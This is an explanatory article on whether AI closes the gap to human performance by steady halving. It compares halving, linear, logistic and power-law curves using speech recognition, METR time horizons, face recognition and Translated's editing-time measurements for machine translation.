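# Whether AI closes the distance to human-level performance by steady halving

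## What the halving claim says and which curves it competes with

According to the steady-halving claim, the distance between artificial intelligence (AI) and human performance on hard tasks shrinks by a constant fraction every few years. A system that closes half of the distance in three years, for example, would close half of the remainder in the next three. Researchers and engineers have made such claims about speech recognition, image recognition and translation. Forecasters like them because a constant rate would let anyone compute, from a few past measurements, when a machine will match people on a task. Whether a machine ever will depends on details of the definition that informal versions of the claim leave out.

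### Benchmarks, error rates and gaps

Researchers usually measure AI systems with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule. Where every answer is either right or wrong, the error rate is the share of wrong answers. Speech recognition needs a slightly more elaborate count, because a system can also leave words out or add words that nobody spoke. Cole, Mariani and colleagues (1995), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Human Language Technology*, give the usual formula for the word error rate in per cent:

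E = 100 × (S + I + D) / N

N is the number of words in the test, S the number the system replaced with wrong ones, I the number it inserted, and D the number it dropped.

Error rates depend on the benchmark. In the mid-1990s, according to the same survey, the best systems had error rates of 0.3% on strings of spoken digits of known length and 7.2% on sentences read aloud from business news, and got about half of the words wrong in ordinary telephone conversations. Speech researchers moved to harder tests as they mastered the easier ones, so a single series that combines such results reflects changes in the tests as well as in the machines.

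The human baseline is the score that specified people reached on the same problems under stated conditions. The gap is the measured distance between a system's current performance and a stated end point, which can be the human baseline or a perfect score. A baseline from one setting carries over poorly to another. In 2017, the press was reporting human-level results on Switchboard, a benchmark of 40 telephone conversations between native English speakers. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*, a blog post from that year, accepted that error rates had fallen dramatically but denied that machines had reached human level, because the recognisers of the day worked only for some people, most of the time.

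### The formula

With g(t) for the gap after t years, g0 for the gap at the start and h for the halving time, the claim is:

g(t) = g0 × 2^(−t/h)

After one halving time, half of the gap remains; after two, a quarter; after ten, about a thousandth. The choice of one half is a convention. A gap that shrinks by 20% a year has a halving time of 3.1 years, and either number describes the same curve. The claim makes a real prediction only if the halving time, h, stays constant, because a formula in which h can change from year to year fits any falling series.

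An early printed example comes from speech research, where Cole and colleagues reported in 1995 that word error rates were dropping "by a factor of 2 every two years". This is the formula with h = 2 and a perfect score as the end point. They gave no series of measurements with the figure. A year earlier, in *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, Makhoul and Schwartz reported that word error had fallen by more than a factor of 5 over the preceding decade. A fivefold fall in ten years is one halving every 4.3 years, whereas halving every two years would have cut errors 32-fold. The discrepancy may be smaller than this because Makhoul and Schwartz wrote "more than", and the two reviews may have referred to different tests.

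### Human level or a perfect score

The end point matters more than the halving time. Suppose that a system makes 20% errors, that people make 5% on the same problems, and that h is 3 years. If the gap to human level halves, the system's error follows

E(t) = Eh + (E0 − Eh) × 2^(−t/h)

where E0 is the starting error and Eh the human error. The 15-point gap falls to 7.5 points, then to 3.75, and never to zero. If instead the error above a perfect score halves, the system's error is simply E0 × 2^(−t/h), and nothing happens to the curve when it passes the human level.

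| Years | Error if the gap to human level halves | Error if the distance to a perfect score halves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10% |
| 6 | 8.75% | 5% |
| 9 | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| 12 | 5.9% | 1.25% |

After six years the system in the right-hand column matches human performance, and after nine it makes half as many errors as people do. The system in the middle column is still behind people after twelve years and will be behind after a hundred. The columns differ by only 2.5 points after the first three years, so someone who looks at the early data and speaks loosely of "halving the gap" could mean either pattern.

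A system's error rate and its gap to human level cannot both halve steadily. If the human error rate is 5% and the system's falls from 20% to 10% to 5%, the gap goes from 15 points to 5 to zero, so it does not shrink by a constant fraction.

With a perfect score as the end point, the date at which the machine passes people has a simple formula:

t = h × log2(E0/Eh)

In the example this is 3 × log2(4), or 6 years. If the human baseline were the 2.5% error rate of careful experts instead of the 5% rate of the recruited test-takers, the crossing would move from year 6 to year 9. Changing the baseline by a factor of two always moves the date by one halving time, whatever the size of the errors.

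Speech researchers in the early 1990s described the remaining distance as a ratio of error rates. In *Speech Recognition Technology*, Levinson (1994) recounts a colloquium at which a substantial number of participants held that the best experimental systems were only a factor of ten in error rate away from human performance. That is log2(10), or about 3.3 halvings. Engineers use the same factor of ten when they count reliability in "nines", as in 99% and 99.9%. If the error rate halved every two years, 3.3 halvings would take less than seven years, and speech recognition would have reached human level around 2001. Neither Levinson nor Cole and colleagues made that forecast, and human-level performance was still disputed in 2017, in the blog post quoted above.

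Levinson objected to the task used to compare machines with people. Some participants thought machines already recognised spoken requests for airline information about as well as people did. Levinson doubted it, and added that researchers had tailored the task to what their systems could do, so it only vaguely resembled natural conversation. A ratio of error rates on it therefore measured the distance to human performance on an exercise that people never do. Levinson expected human-level recognition to take 40 to 50 years and to need a change in the underlying science. Counting halvings on the existing tests would not have revealed this.

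### Why doubling abilities is a different claim

Much public discussion of AI progress concerns abilities that double, which is a different claim from steady halving. An error rate cannot fall below zero and a score cannot exceed 100%, so a system that scores 60% cannot double its score. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, therefore looked for a measure without a ceiling. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's updated estimates of the time horizon's doubling time as 196 days over 2019–2025 and 131 days since 2023.

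The two claims do connect, through the statistical model that METR uses to estimate horizons. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out a version of it in which p is the probability that a system completes a task of human length T:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(T)

α represents the system's ability, and β, which is the same for all systems, represents how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. In this model, each time the horizon doubles, the odds of failure on a given task (the probability of failure divided by the probability of success) fall by a factor of e^β. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, the odds of failure on every task therefore shrink at a constant exponential rate, and once failures are rare this amounts to a steady halving of the error rate.

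Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without the model's assumption of a straight-line relation between human time and difficulty for AI. They found that the relation was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. They estimate that moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal multiples of the horizon are therefore unequal steps in ability, so a constant doubling time for the horizon does not establish a constant halving time for errors, even on METR's own tasks.

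### The rival curves

Of the many paths a falling error rate can follow, three are serious alternatives to steady halving. In the table, all of them start at 20% error and reach 10% after three years, so they differ only after that.

| Curve | Formula in this example (E in per cent, t in years) | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 9 | Year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady halving | E = 20 × 2^(−t/3) | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
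| Straight line | E = 20 − (10/3) × t | 10% | 0% | – | – |
| Logistic curve | E/(100 − E) = 0.25 × 2.25^(−t/3) | 10% | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Power law in time | E = 20 / (1 + t/3) | 10% | 6.7% | 5% | 4% |

If the gap follows a straight line, g(t) = g0 − bt, it shrinks by b points every year, and the last stretch takes no longer than any earlier stretch of the same size. The line reaches the end point on a definite date and would then fall below zero error, so it can only describe a limited period. People who extrapolate a benchmark score with a ruler implicitly assume this curve.

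The pessimistic alternative is a power law in time, g(t) = g0 × (1 + t/c)^(−a), where c and a are positive constants. Each halving takes longer than the one before. In the example, the halvings take 3, 6, 12 and 24 years, and error falls to 1% after 57 years, compared with 13 under steady halving. The gap still shrinks toward zero, but closing the last part of it takes most of the time.

The logistic curve is S-shaped when one plots accuracy against time: slow at first, fast in the middle, slow again near the top. For an error rate E, written as a fraction, the formula is

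E(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − t0)))

where t0 is the moment at which the system gets half of the problems right and k sets the speed. The odds of error, E/(1 − E), fall by a constant factor per unit of time. Forecasters use the curve widely. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a paper of 2025, for instance, assumes a relation of this shape between general measures of a model's capability and its score on a benchmark.

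Near the ceiling, logistic growth is almost the same as steady halving of the error. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) describes logistic growth as proportional to both the quantity's current size and the room left below the ceiling. Applied to accuracy with a ceiling of 100%, the paper's equation implies that the error E shrinks at a proportional rate of k × (1 − E). This rate is half of its final value when the error is 50%, 80% of it when the error is 20%, and 95% of it when the error is 5%. From there on, the error halves about every ln(2)/k years, or every 2.6 years in the table's example. Advocates of the two curves therefore disagree mainly about the early part, where a logistic error rate hardly moves. With the same k, it takes about as long to fall from 80% to 67% as from 20% to 10%.

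The agreement near the top holds only if the growth process is logistic, and early data cannot settle that. Sandberg and colleagues drew a family of S-shaped curves that coincide up to the halfway point and share the same ceiling. After that point, growth slows in proportion to the remaining room in one curve, and to its square, cube or tenth power in the others. The curves differ greatly in the last stretch. The first gives steady halving, but with the square, the gap shrinks like 1/t, a power law, and each halving takes twice as long as the last. A researcher whose data stop at 50% accuracy cannot tell these curves apart, however precise the measurements.

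Two curves fitted to METR's data disagree about whether growth is already slowing. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that the turning point, after which growth slows, had already passed on 6 June 2025. Their curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, but they warned that the two fits optimise different things and that the data alone could exclude neither. More than four years earlier, Sandberg and colleagues had cautioned that such fits typically place the turning point close to the present. Nguyen and Fithian's version of the METR plot, which runs to Claude Mythos in May 2026, still shows an exponential rise, which counts against a turning point in mid-2025 but does not exclude a later one.

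### The test on a logarithmic plot

Taking logarithms of the halving formula gives

log2 g(t) = log2 g0 − t/h

If the gap halves steadily, a plot of its base-2 logarithm against time is a straight line that drops one unit every h years, where h is the halving time. On the same plot, a gap that shrinks by a fixed amount each year bends downward more and more steeply as it nears zero. A power law flattens out. A logistic curve starts almost level, bends downward and then straightens.

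The choice of axis can reverse a conclusion about progress. The 2017 blog post *more on progress in image recognition* withdraws its author's earlier claim that progress was slowing down, which was based on each year adding fewer percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, so gains in percentage points must shrink near the top even if errors keep falling at the same proportional rate. When the author plotted the negative logarithm of the error for six sets of test images, progress continued on all of them with one possible exception, and some of the lines looked straight. The author judged the plots by eye, which is a weak test, but the reason for changing the axis is sound.

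A series on face recognition clearly fails the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures how often software fails to find a person's matching photograph in a database. Machine Design's *Facial Recognition Software Improves by a Factor of 20 Since 2014* lists failure rates of 5% in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. The rate fell 25-fold over the whole period, an average of one halving every 1.7 years, but the halving time was about 12 years in the first four years and about 11 months in the next four. A straight line on the logarithmic plot from 2010 to 2018 would pass through 1% in 2014, a quarter of the measured rate. NIST attributed the improvement to convolutional neural networks, a type of machine-learning system well suited to images, as Biometric Update's *Facial recognition 20 times more accurate with advances in convolutional neural networks* reports.

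A bend can also come from a mistake about the end point. Many benchmarks have an error floor, a level of error that no system can get below, for instance because some of the reference answers are wrong. Suppose the floor is 2% and the remaining error, 18% at the start, halves every three years. Measured every three years, the total error is then 20%, 11%, 6.5%, 4.25%, 3.1% and 2.6%. An analyst who plots this against a perfect score will see the halving time lengthen from 3.5 years to more than 10 and conclude that progress is stalling, although the removable error is still halving every three years. Progress can also seem to speed up near the end if the analyst subtracts a floor that doesn't exist. For example, if the error is really halving towards zero, from 20% to 10%, 5% and 2.5%, subtracting a 2% floor leaves gaps of 18, 8, 3 and 0.5 points.

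Correcting for a floor is therefore necessary, but an analyst who is free to choose the floor after seeing the data can make many slowing series look like steady halving. For example, the power law in the table gives errors of 20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5% and 4%. After a supposed floor of 3.2% is subtracted, a straight line on a logarithmic plot accounts for 99.7% of the variation in the five results, with an apparent halving time of 2.8 years, even though the underlying curve has no constant halving time. The floor therefore has to come from outside the series, for example from an audit of the reference answers. When human level is the end point, the human baseline also has to come from outside the series.

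### How few halvings there are to count

Even with the right end point, most series are too short for the test to be very informative. If systems start at 50% error on a benchmark, the error can halve only 4.6 times before it reaches 2%. Makhoul and Schwartz reported a fall in speech recognition errors over a decade that amounts to little more than two halvings. The NIST series covers 4.6 halvings but has only three points.

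Kwa and colleagues observe that benchmarks saturate increasingly quickly, meaning that the best systems score too near the top for the test to separate them. *Technical Performance*, a 2026 review from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), finds that tests meant to challenge systems for years now last months. When progress is this fast, the gap to human performance halves many times a year, but there are few years of scores for checking whether the rate is constant. Benchmark designers also tend to choose problems that the best models of the day fail, which biases the comparison with human performance from the start.

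Sampling error makes the shortage worse. In the table of rival curves, the error after two halvings is 5.0% for steady halving and 4.7% for the logistic curve. On a benchmark of 1,000 problems, chance alone can move a measured error of 5% by about 1.4 points in either direction (two standard errors). A test would need about 22,000 problems to reduce that margin to the difference between the two curves. The power law, at 6.7%, is easier to distinguish from steady halving, but on 1,000 problems the difference is only slightly larger than the sampling margin.

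### Halving per year and halving per unit of effort

The halving time is measured in calendar years. Researchers also report a different quantity, how much the error falls for a given increase in training data, computing power or money. Makhoul and Schwartz describe a benchmark of spoken queries about naval vessels on which the error was inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of training data, so quadrupling the data halved the error. They suspected the result was partly an artefact, because the test sentences followed the same patterns as the training sentences. On sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, doubling the data in then-recent experiments had not significantly reduced the error.

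The relation they describe is a power law in effort. With D for the amount of data and c and a for constants, the error is

E = c × D^(−a)

and a is one half in the naval example. This turns into steady halving over time only if the data grow exponentially. If D doubles every d years, the halving time is d/a, so data that double every year would halve the error every two years. If researchers instead add the same amount of data each year, the error follows a power law in time, and each halving requires the total stock of data, and so the total elapsed time, to quadruple.

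Progress can thus be steady from year to year while each halving takes far more resources than the last. Five halvings at a = 1/2 take 4^5, or 1,024, times the data. A series may also leave its straight line because a budget stopped growing, even if the methods work as well as before. The same condition applies to the straight lines in the 2017 post on image recognition. The author took them as a sign of constant returns to computing power, provided that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, continued.

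## Translation measured by editing time

Translated, a company in Rome that sells human and machine translation, measures its mach translation by how long professionals take to correct its output. In December 2022 it published results from several years of these measurements and forecast that machines would match professional translators before the end of the decade. The data are useful for testing steady halving because human-level performance is also expressed as editing time. The company found that editing time had fallen along a straight line, which challenges the claim that the gap halves steadily.

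### Seconds per word

Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* describes a measure called Time to Edit (TTE). Professional translators work in Matecat, a program that shows them a machine's suggestion for each segment of a text. TTE is the total time a translator spends checking and correcting a segment, divided by the number of words in the original. Marco Trombetti, Translated's co-founder and chief executive, told Slator, a news site for the language industry, that the company began correcting machine output in 2002. It adopted TTE as its standard measure in 2011.

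Translated prefers TTE to automatic scores such as BLEU, which measures how much a translation's words and phrases overlap with those of a reference translation. It also prefers TTE to a count of edits, because a translator may need a long time to notice and understand a single wrong character, even though the sentence would be almost perfect by number of edits.

Slator's *Human Translation Speed 2023* cites industry estimates that translators produce 2,000 to 3,000 words a day without machine help and up to 7,000 when editing machine output. Over an eight-hour day, that is 10 to 14 seconds per word without machine help and about 4 seconds with it. A TTE of 2 seconds would mean 14,400 words in that time, so TTE must leave out a good part of a translator's working day.

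The study covers more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelance translators, whom the company selected for their performance. Average TTE was around 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and 2 seconds in January 2023, according to TNW's *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023). A translation that needs no changes takes about 1 second per word to check. Warner explains in *The Great Gap* that a translator needs this time to read a word, judge that it fits and move on. With 1 second as the end point, the gap fell from 2.5 seconds to 1 second, so machines closed 60% of it in about eight years.

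### The forecast of parity around 2028

Translated called the downward trend "surprisingly linear". TNW reported that the company's researchers had expected progress to slow as machines approached human level. Extending the line to 1 second gave slightly different dates in different announcements. Translated's December 2022 press release, *The Speed of Progress Towards Singularity in AI*, put parity about six years away. A month later, TNW put it at around five years. The company's head of content told Warner that parity could come in 2027 or not until 2029.

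MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* misstates the rate of decline in editing time. It gives an average of around 3 seconds in 2017 and just over 2 seconds at the end of 2022, which is a decline of nearly a fifth of a second per year, but it reports the rate as a little more than a tenth. At a tenth of a second per year, the remaining second would take about ten years, and parity would come in the early 2030s instead of the 2027 or 2028 that MultiLingual reports.

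Translated calls parity "singularity", a much narrower use of a word that usually refers to machine intelligence growing beyond human control. According to Wooten's *Human Translation Skills Needed Today and After the Singularity*, Trombetti's full definition also requires the machine to deliver a translation within half a second and at less than a thousandth of the human price. Trombetti told TNW that he expected parity within the decade for the top 10 languages and texts of average complexity, but that it might never come for some rare languages and subjects.

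The 1-second end point is also less definite than it appears. Translated's report compares the machine with a colleague's translation that needs no editing. Its press release instead compares the time spent correcting the machine with the time spent correcting a peer, whose work may well need editing. Even after a top translator has reviewed a machine translation, about 10 errors per 1,000 words remain by the company's count. If correcting a colleague's ordinary draft took 1.5 seconds per word, the straight line would have reached human level in 2025. A later company page, Translated's *Time to Edit (TTE)*, associates singularity with a TTE that approaches zero, although reading a sentence always takes some time.

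### How the filters shape the curve

Translated averaged only part of its editing data. It kept high-quality completed jobs into English, French, German, Spanish, Italian or Portuguese, and only sentences for which the translator had no match in a translation memory, a store of earlier translations. It then removed several groups of sentences, and each removal could affect the curve's shape as well as its height.

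Translated's most consequential choice was to drop sentences that translators left unedited. It reasoned that these provide no information about TTE, but a translator still has to read a sentence before approving it, and one of the main ways machine translation improves is by producing more sentences that need no edits. Suppose that edited sentences always take 3 seconds per word and unedited ones 1 second. If the share of unedited sentences rises from 20% to 60%, the average over all sentences falls from 2.6 to 1.8 seconds, while the average over edited sentences stays at 3. Phrase's *98*, a post by a vendor of translation software, has a comparable case in which average editing time reflects the improvement, falling from 4.8 to 3.6 seconds, when Phrase counts the untouched segments.

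The filter also conflicts with the forecast. The 1-second end point is the time it takes to check a translation that needs no editing, but the company excluded machine translations like these. Reading and editing a sentence takes longer than only reading it, so the average over edited sentences should stay above 1 second however good the machine becomes. The straight line would therefore have to bend before it reached the end point. Because the filter would cause this bend, it would not be evidence of a slowdown in the technology.

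This problem has probably grown since 2022. TuttoTech's *Translated rilascia Lara 3, l’IA che batte ChatGPT e Claude* (2026) describes a blind test in which Translated had professionals judge 16,800 translations from English into 21 languages. For 82% of those by Lara 3, the company's newest model, at least two of three translators accepted the translation without changes. The company ran the test itself, and accepting a sentence in a test is different from leaving it unedited in paid work. But if the share in ordinary work were anywhere near as high, the 2022 filter would now discard most of the sentences, and the average would cover only the machine's failures. Evidence from outside the company also suggests this. Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* reports on a study of 119 Wikipedia articles in which editors changed 27% of the AI-translated text before publication.

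Translated also removed sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word, reasoning that such times suggested interruptions or unusual complexity. Discarding interruptions is reasonable because they don't reflect the quality of the machine translation. But a very bad machine suggestion can also take more than 10 seconds per word to repair, and such suggestions were presumably more common in 2015 than in 2022. If so, the cut-off lowered the early averages more than the late ones. That would have hidden part of the improvement, and could have made a decline that was steep at first and then slower look like a straight line.

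The sample also excludes large customers, whose jobs use customised translation models and large translation memories. Translators edit these jobs much faster than average, so leaving them out raises TTE and makes parity look further away than it was for those customers. *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters*, a post on the blog of Translated's own translation engine, ModernMT, confirms that systems tuned for large clients were already doing better than the sample. The effect on the slope is harder to judge. If the tuned systems improved early and then levelled off, including them would have made the overall improvement slow over time.

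Translated picked target languages with plentiful data and, in its own words, "proven MT efficiency" (MT is machine translation). This favors languages that machines already translate well, so the resulting rate may not hold for languages they translate badly.

According to the ModernMT post, translators also used machine suggestions only when they found them useful. In 2015 they may have ignored the suggestions for difficult texts, which would be missing from the early averages. If they began using suggestions for harder texts as the machine improved, the sample became harder over the years, and TTE fell more slowly than it would have on a benchmark with fixed texts.

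A further doubt about TTE is that editing time also falls if translators overlook more errors. Carol Bereuter, a medical translator whom Realtid quotes from a BBC report, found an AI translation that had turned "micro" into "milli", which would make a dose a thousand times too high. She said that errors had become much harder to detect because the text now sounds natural. During the years of Translated's study, however, the number of errors in the translations it delivered did not change significantly, so careless checking does not seem to explain the time saved in those years.

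Translated has an obvious interest in the result because it sells professional translation and owns ModernMT. On 21 December 2022 it predicted that parity would bring ten times as many requests for professional translation and at least a hundred times the demand for machine translation (Translated, 2022). However, it left out large customers and sentences with a match in the translation memory, and both exclusions raised TTE, making its machines look worse. The filters do not look like an attempt to bring the date forward, but they do mean that the straight line describes a carefully selected part of the work.

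### A line drawn through several engines

The translators in the study could choose their translation engine, and the mix changed over the years. The data came first from Google's statistical system, which Translated dates to 2015–2016, and then from Google's neural system. In 2018 Translated introduced ModernMT, which learns from translators' corrections as they work, and almost all of them soon preferred it. The editing times of 3.5 seconds in 2015 and 2 seconds in January 2023 therefore come from different kinds of system made by different companies.

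Translated expected TTE to drop whenever a major new model arrived, and was surprised that it fell so smoothly. It attributes this to translators adopting each upgrade when they wanted to, which spread the effect over time. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the forecast. Suppose that one engine always takes 3.5 seconds per word to correct and a newer one always takes 2 seconds. If an eighth of the translators switch each year, average TTE falls in a straight line for eight years and then stays at 2 seconds, although neither engine has improved.

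The actual series is less extreme, because it includes more than two engines and ModernMT kept learning. Some of the steady decline may still reflect how quickly translators changed their tools, which is no guide to how fast the next engine will improve. Separate curves for each engine would show whether it does.

Matecat also changed during the study. Translated considers the effect negligible, partly because the time spent checking perfect translations remained stable. That is good evidence that translators did not simply start reading faster, but weaker evidence that the changes to Matecat didn't speed up corrections, since a better search function or keyboard shortcut would only save time on sentences that needed editing. The ModernMT post attributes the progress partly to the efficiency of the company's whole translation operation, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only the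 engine mattered.

### Why progress might slow, and why it might not

Logrus Global, another translation company, rejected the straight line soon after Trombetti showed it at an industry conference in June 2022. The company's *The path to signularity is not linear* argues that the cost of improving an AI system grows exponentially as developers try to halve its error rate, so progress should slow down and machines might never reach the end point.

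The company supported this with its own experiment, which compared a small translation model with a very large one from Meta. By Logrus Global's figures, the small model had 7.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and the large one had 4.7 billion, about 600 times as many. The experiment used hLEPOR, an automatic score on which higher is better. After fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular kind of text, the small model scored 0.49 and the large one 0.60, a difference of 0.11 points.

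The experiment shows that increasing model size alone is an inefficient way to improve translation. Making better use of data through fine-tuning raised the small model's score from 0.37 to 0.49. That is slightly above the 0.48 that the large model, with several hundred times more parameters, scored before fine-tuning. The experiment does not measure editing time or give a yearly rate of improvement.

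Translated accepts that progress becomes more expensive. Its hypothesis is that each further unit of progress takes exponentially more resources than the one before, and that the industry supplies them. It pointed to computing power that doubles every two years, a volume of translated words that grows by 6.2% a year, and training methods that became 44 times more efficient between 2012 and 2019. In a formula, with R for resources, R0 for their starting level and c for the seconds gained with each doubling, the hypothesis is:

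TTE = TTE0 − c × log2(R/R0)

If resources double every d years, TTE falls in a straight line, by c/d seconds a year. The company's figures allow a rough estimate of c. Computing power contributes half a doubling a year and efficiency gains contribute about 0.8, so effective computing power for training would double about 1.3 times a year. TTE fell by 0.19 seconds a year, or roughly 0.15 seconds per doubling. Removing the last second would take almost seven more doublings, which is more than a hundredfold increase in effective computing power. This estimate assumes that translation engines kept pace with the general trends, and it ignores data, which grow 6.2% a year and so take more than eleven years to double.

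The two companies agree that costs rise exponentially but disagree about what each increase achieves. Translated expects it to cut editing time by a fixed number of seconds, while Logrus Global expects it to remove a fixed fraction of the remaining error. Logrus Global's premise amounts to the power law in effort from the previous section, and it produces steady halving when combined with Translated's exponential growth in resources. Progress measured in seconds slows down, as Logrus Global expects, but the proportional rate of improvement stays constant.

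Translated's later plans could test its hypothesis. *The Power of Languages* reports that the company trained Lara, a model it launched in 2024, with 1.2 million hours of computing on graphics processors and planned to use 20 million hours in 2025. That is a 17-fold increase, or about four doublings. At 0.15 seconds per doubling, TTE should fall by 0.6 seconds, as much as in three years at the old pace. If the company carried out the plan and used the hours for training, the hypothesis predicts a sudden drop, so a steady decline at the old pace would count against it.

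### Two curves through the same two values

The two published averages are enough to calculate how much the disagreement matters for the forecast. The average was 3.5 seconds at the start of 2015 and 2 seconds at the start of 2023, and the end point is 1 second. A straight line through the two averages falls by 1.5 seconds in eight years, or 0.1875 seconds a year. At that rate, the last second takes another 5.3 years, so the line reaches the end point in the spring of 2028, which matches the company's forecast.

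For steady halving, the gap shrinks from 2.5 seconds to 1 second over the same period. The halving time is

h = 8 / log2(2.5) ≈ 6.05 years

and with t in years since the start of 2015, the curve is

TTE = 1 + 2.5 × 2^(−t/6.05)

| Start of year | Straight line (seconds per word) | Steady halving (seconds per word) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 2017 | 3.13 | 2.99 |
| 2019 | 2.75 | 2.58 |
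| 2021 | 2.38 | 2.26 |
| 2023 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2025 | 1.63 | 1.80 |
| 2027 | 1.25 | 1.63 |
| 2029 | 0.88 | 1.50 |

Up to 2023 the curves differ by at most 0.17 seconds. With 2 billion edits, chance hardly affects the averages, but a change in the mix of engines, texts or translators could easily shift them by that much. The straight line the company found is therefore weak evidence against steady halving. It is stronger evidence against a curve on which each halving takes longer than the last. A power law like those in the previous section's table, fitted to the same two averages, would be 0.32 seconds below the line at the start of 2019, which should be easier to see on a chart.

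MultiLingual's figure of around 3 seconds in 2017 doesn't distinguish steady halving from a straight line either, because it is a rounded average without a month and fits both. Steady halving gives 2.99 seconds for the start of that year, and the straight line gives 3.03 for the middle of it.

After 2023 the curves separate quickly. For the end of 2026, the line predicts 1.25 seconds per word and steady halving predicts 1.63, a difference more than twice as large as any before 2023. By the start of 2029, the line has dropped below the 1 second per word needed to check a flawless translation, which makes no sense, while steady halving is still half a second above it. On the halving curve, machine translation would approach 1 second without reaching it. It could still overtake human translators if their ordinary drafts take more than 1 second per word to correct. If a colleague's draft takes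 1.5 seconds per word, this would happen around the start of 2029.

If TTE instead halves steadily toward zero, the fall from 3.5 to 2 seconds gives a halving time of 9.9 years, and TTE passes 1 second near the end of 2032. The same two measurements are thus compatible with parity in 2028, parity in 2032 or a gap that never fully closes.

### The missing values after 2022

A single average from 2025 or 2026, calculated with the old filters, would distinguish the curves better than all the earlier years combined. Translated does not appear to have published one, though it still promotes the measure. Its *MT/LLM Translation Quality Evaluation Methods* calls TTE a primary indicator of progress toward singularity in translation.

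Some press reports present old figures as current. OKDiario's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (March 2026) puts TTE at 3.5 seconds in 2015 and close to 2 seconds "today", but TNW printed the same figures in January 2023. Sciencing's *We Have No Idea What Happens After Technological Singularity* dates them correctly, giving 2 seconds as the value for 2022.

The mistake matters because a real average of 2 seconds in March 2026 would refute both curves. The line predicts 1.4 seconds for that month and steady halving predicts 1.7, so 2 seconds would mean that progress had stopped for three years. A repeated old figure is not evidence that progress stopped, and it doesn't support the forecast in OKDiario's headline, which moves parity from about 2028 to 2030. The predicted date moves later whenever someone reprints a forecast of "a few years from today" without updating the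 measurement.

*A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* charts Translated's progress from January 2024 to January 2025 in errors per 1,000 words, although *Introducing Lara, a Breakthrough Translation AI System* still defines singularity by the time top translators spend reviewing. Translated's 2022 report put machine translation at around 50 errors per 1,000 words, falling to about 10 after one professional review and 5 after two. The company later claimed 2.4 for Lara. Taken literally, Lara's raw output would contain about half as many errors as a text that two professionals had already corrected. Differences in the texts, the languages or the way reviewers counted errors could explain part of that drop. An error count also does not measure how long a translator would need to find and correct the remaining errors, so the new figures cannot simply extend the editing-time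 series.

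## Translation measured by scores and human judges

The editing times come from one company, Translated, and the last published average dates from January 2023. Automatic scores and human ratings go back further and continue to the present. Most automatic scores compare a machine's translation with a human one. In the field's main annual comparison, human judges rated the best systems of 2025 above professional translators for most language pairs. Human ratings are less useful for testing steady halving, because researchers keep changing the texts, the judges and the scale.

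### What a BLEU score measures

BLEU, the best-known automatic score, counts what share of the machine's words also occur in a human reference translation, and then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. With p1 to p4 for the four shares, the formula is:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for short translations, which could otherwise score well by including only the words most likely to match the reference. It equals 1 if the translation is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the translation.

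Suppose the reference is "the committee will meet again on Monday morning" and a machine writes "the committee will meet again on Tuesday morning". The machine's version matches the reference in seven of its eight words, five of its seven word pairs, four of its six triples and three of its five four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 1/4, and its fourth root is about 0.71, so the translation scores 71 even though it gives the wrong day. Another machine correctly writes "the panel is due to reconvene on Monday morning", but scores zero because none of its four-word sequences occurs in the reference. Researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, so one paraphrase doesn't reduce the total to zero, but a translation still loses points for every departure from the reference's wording.

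A BLEU score of 100 requires wording identical to the reference translation, which a second human translator would almost never produce. A good human translation scores lower, by an amount that depends on the text, the language and the reference. Because BLEU scores alone don't establish a human-level score, nobody can calculate from them how much of the gap to human performance remains.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) shows how far BLEU scores and human ratings can diverge. It describes Google's move from phrase-based translation, which assembles sentences from fragments of earlier translations, to a neural network. Google had people rate French translations of 500 English sentences on a scale from 0 to 6.

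| Translation | BLEU | Mean rating | Gap to human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 | 0.95 |
| Neural system | 40.35 | 4.46 | 0.36 |
| Neural system with extra training to raise BLEU | 41.16 | 4.44 | 0.38 |
| Human | – | 4.82 | – |

Switching to a neural system reduced the distance to a BLEU score of 100 by only 5% but closed 62% of the gap in human ratings. The extra training then raised BLEU by 0.8 points without improving the ratings. Google suggested that the sample may have been too small to detect such a small improvement, or that BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it.

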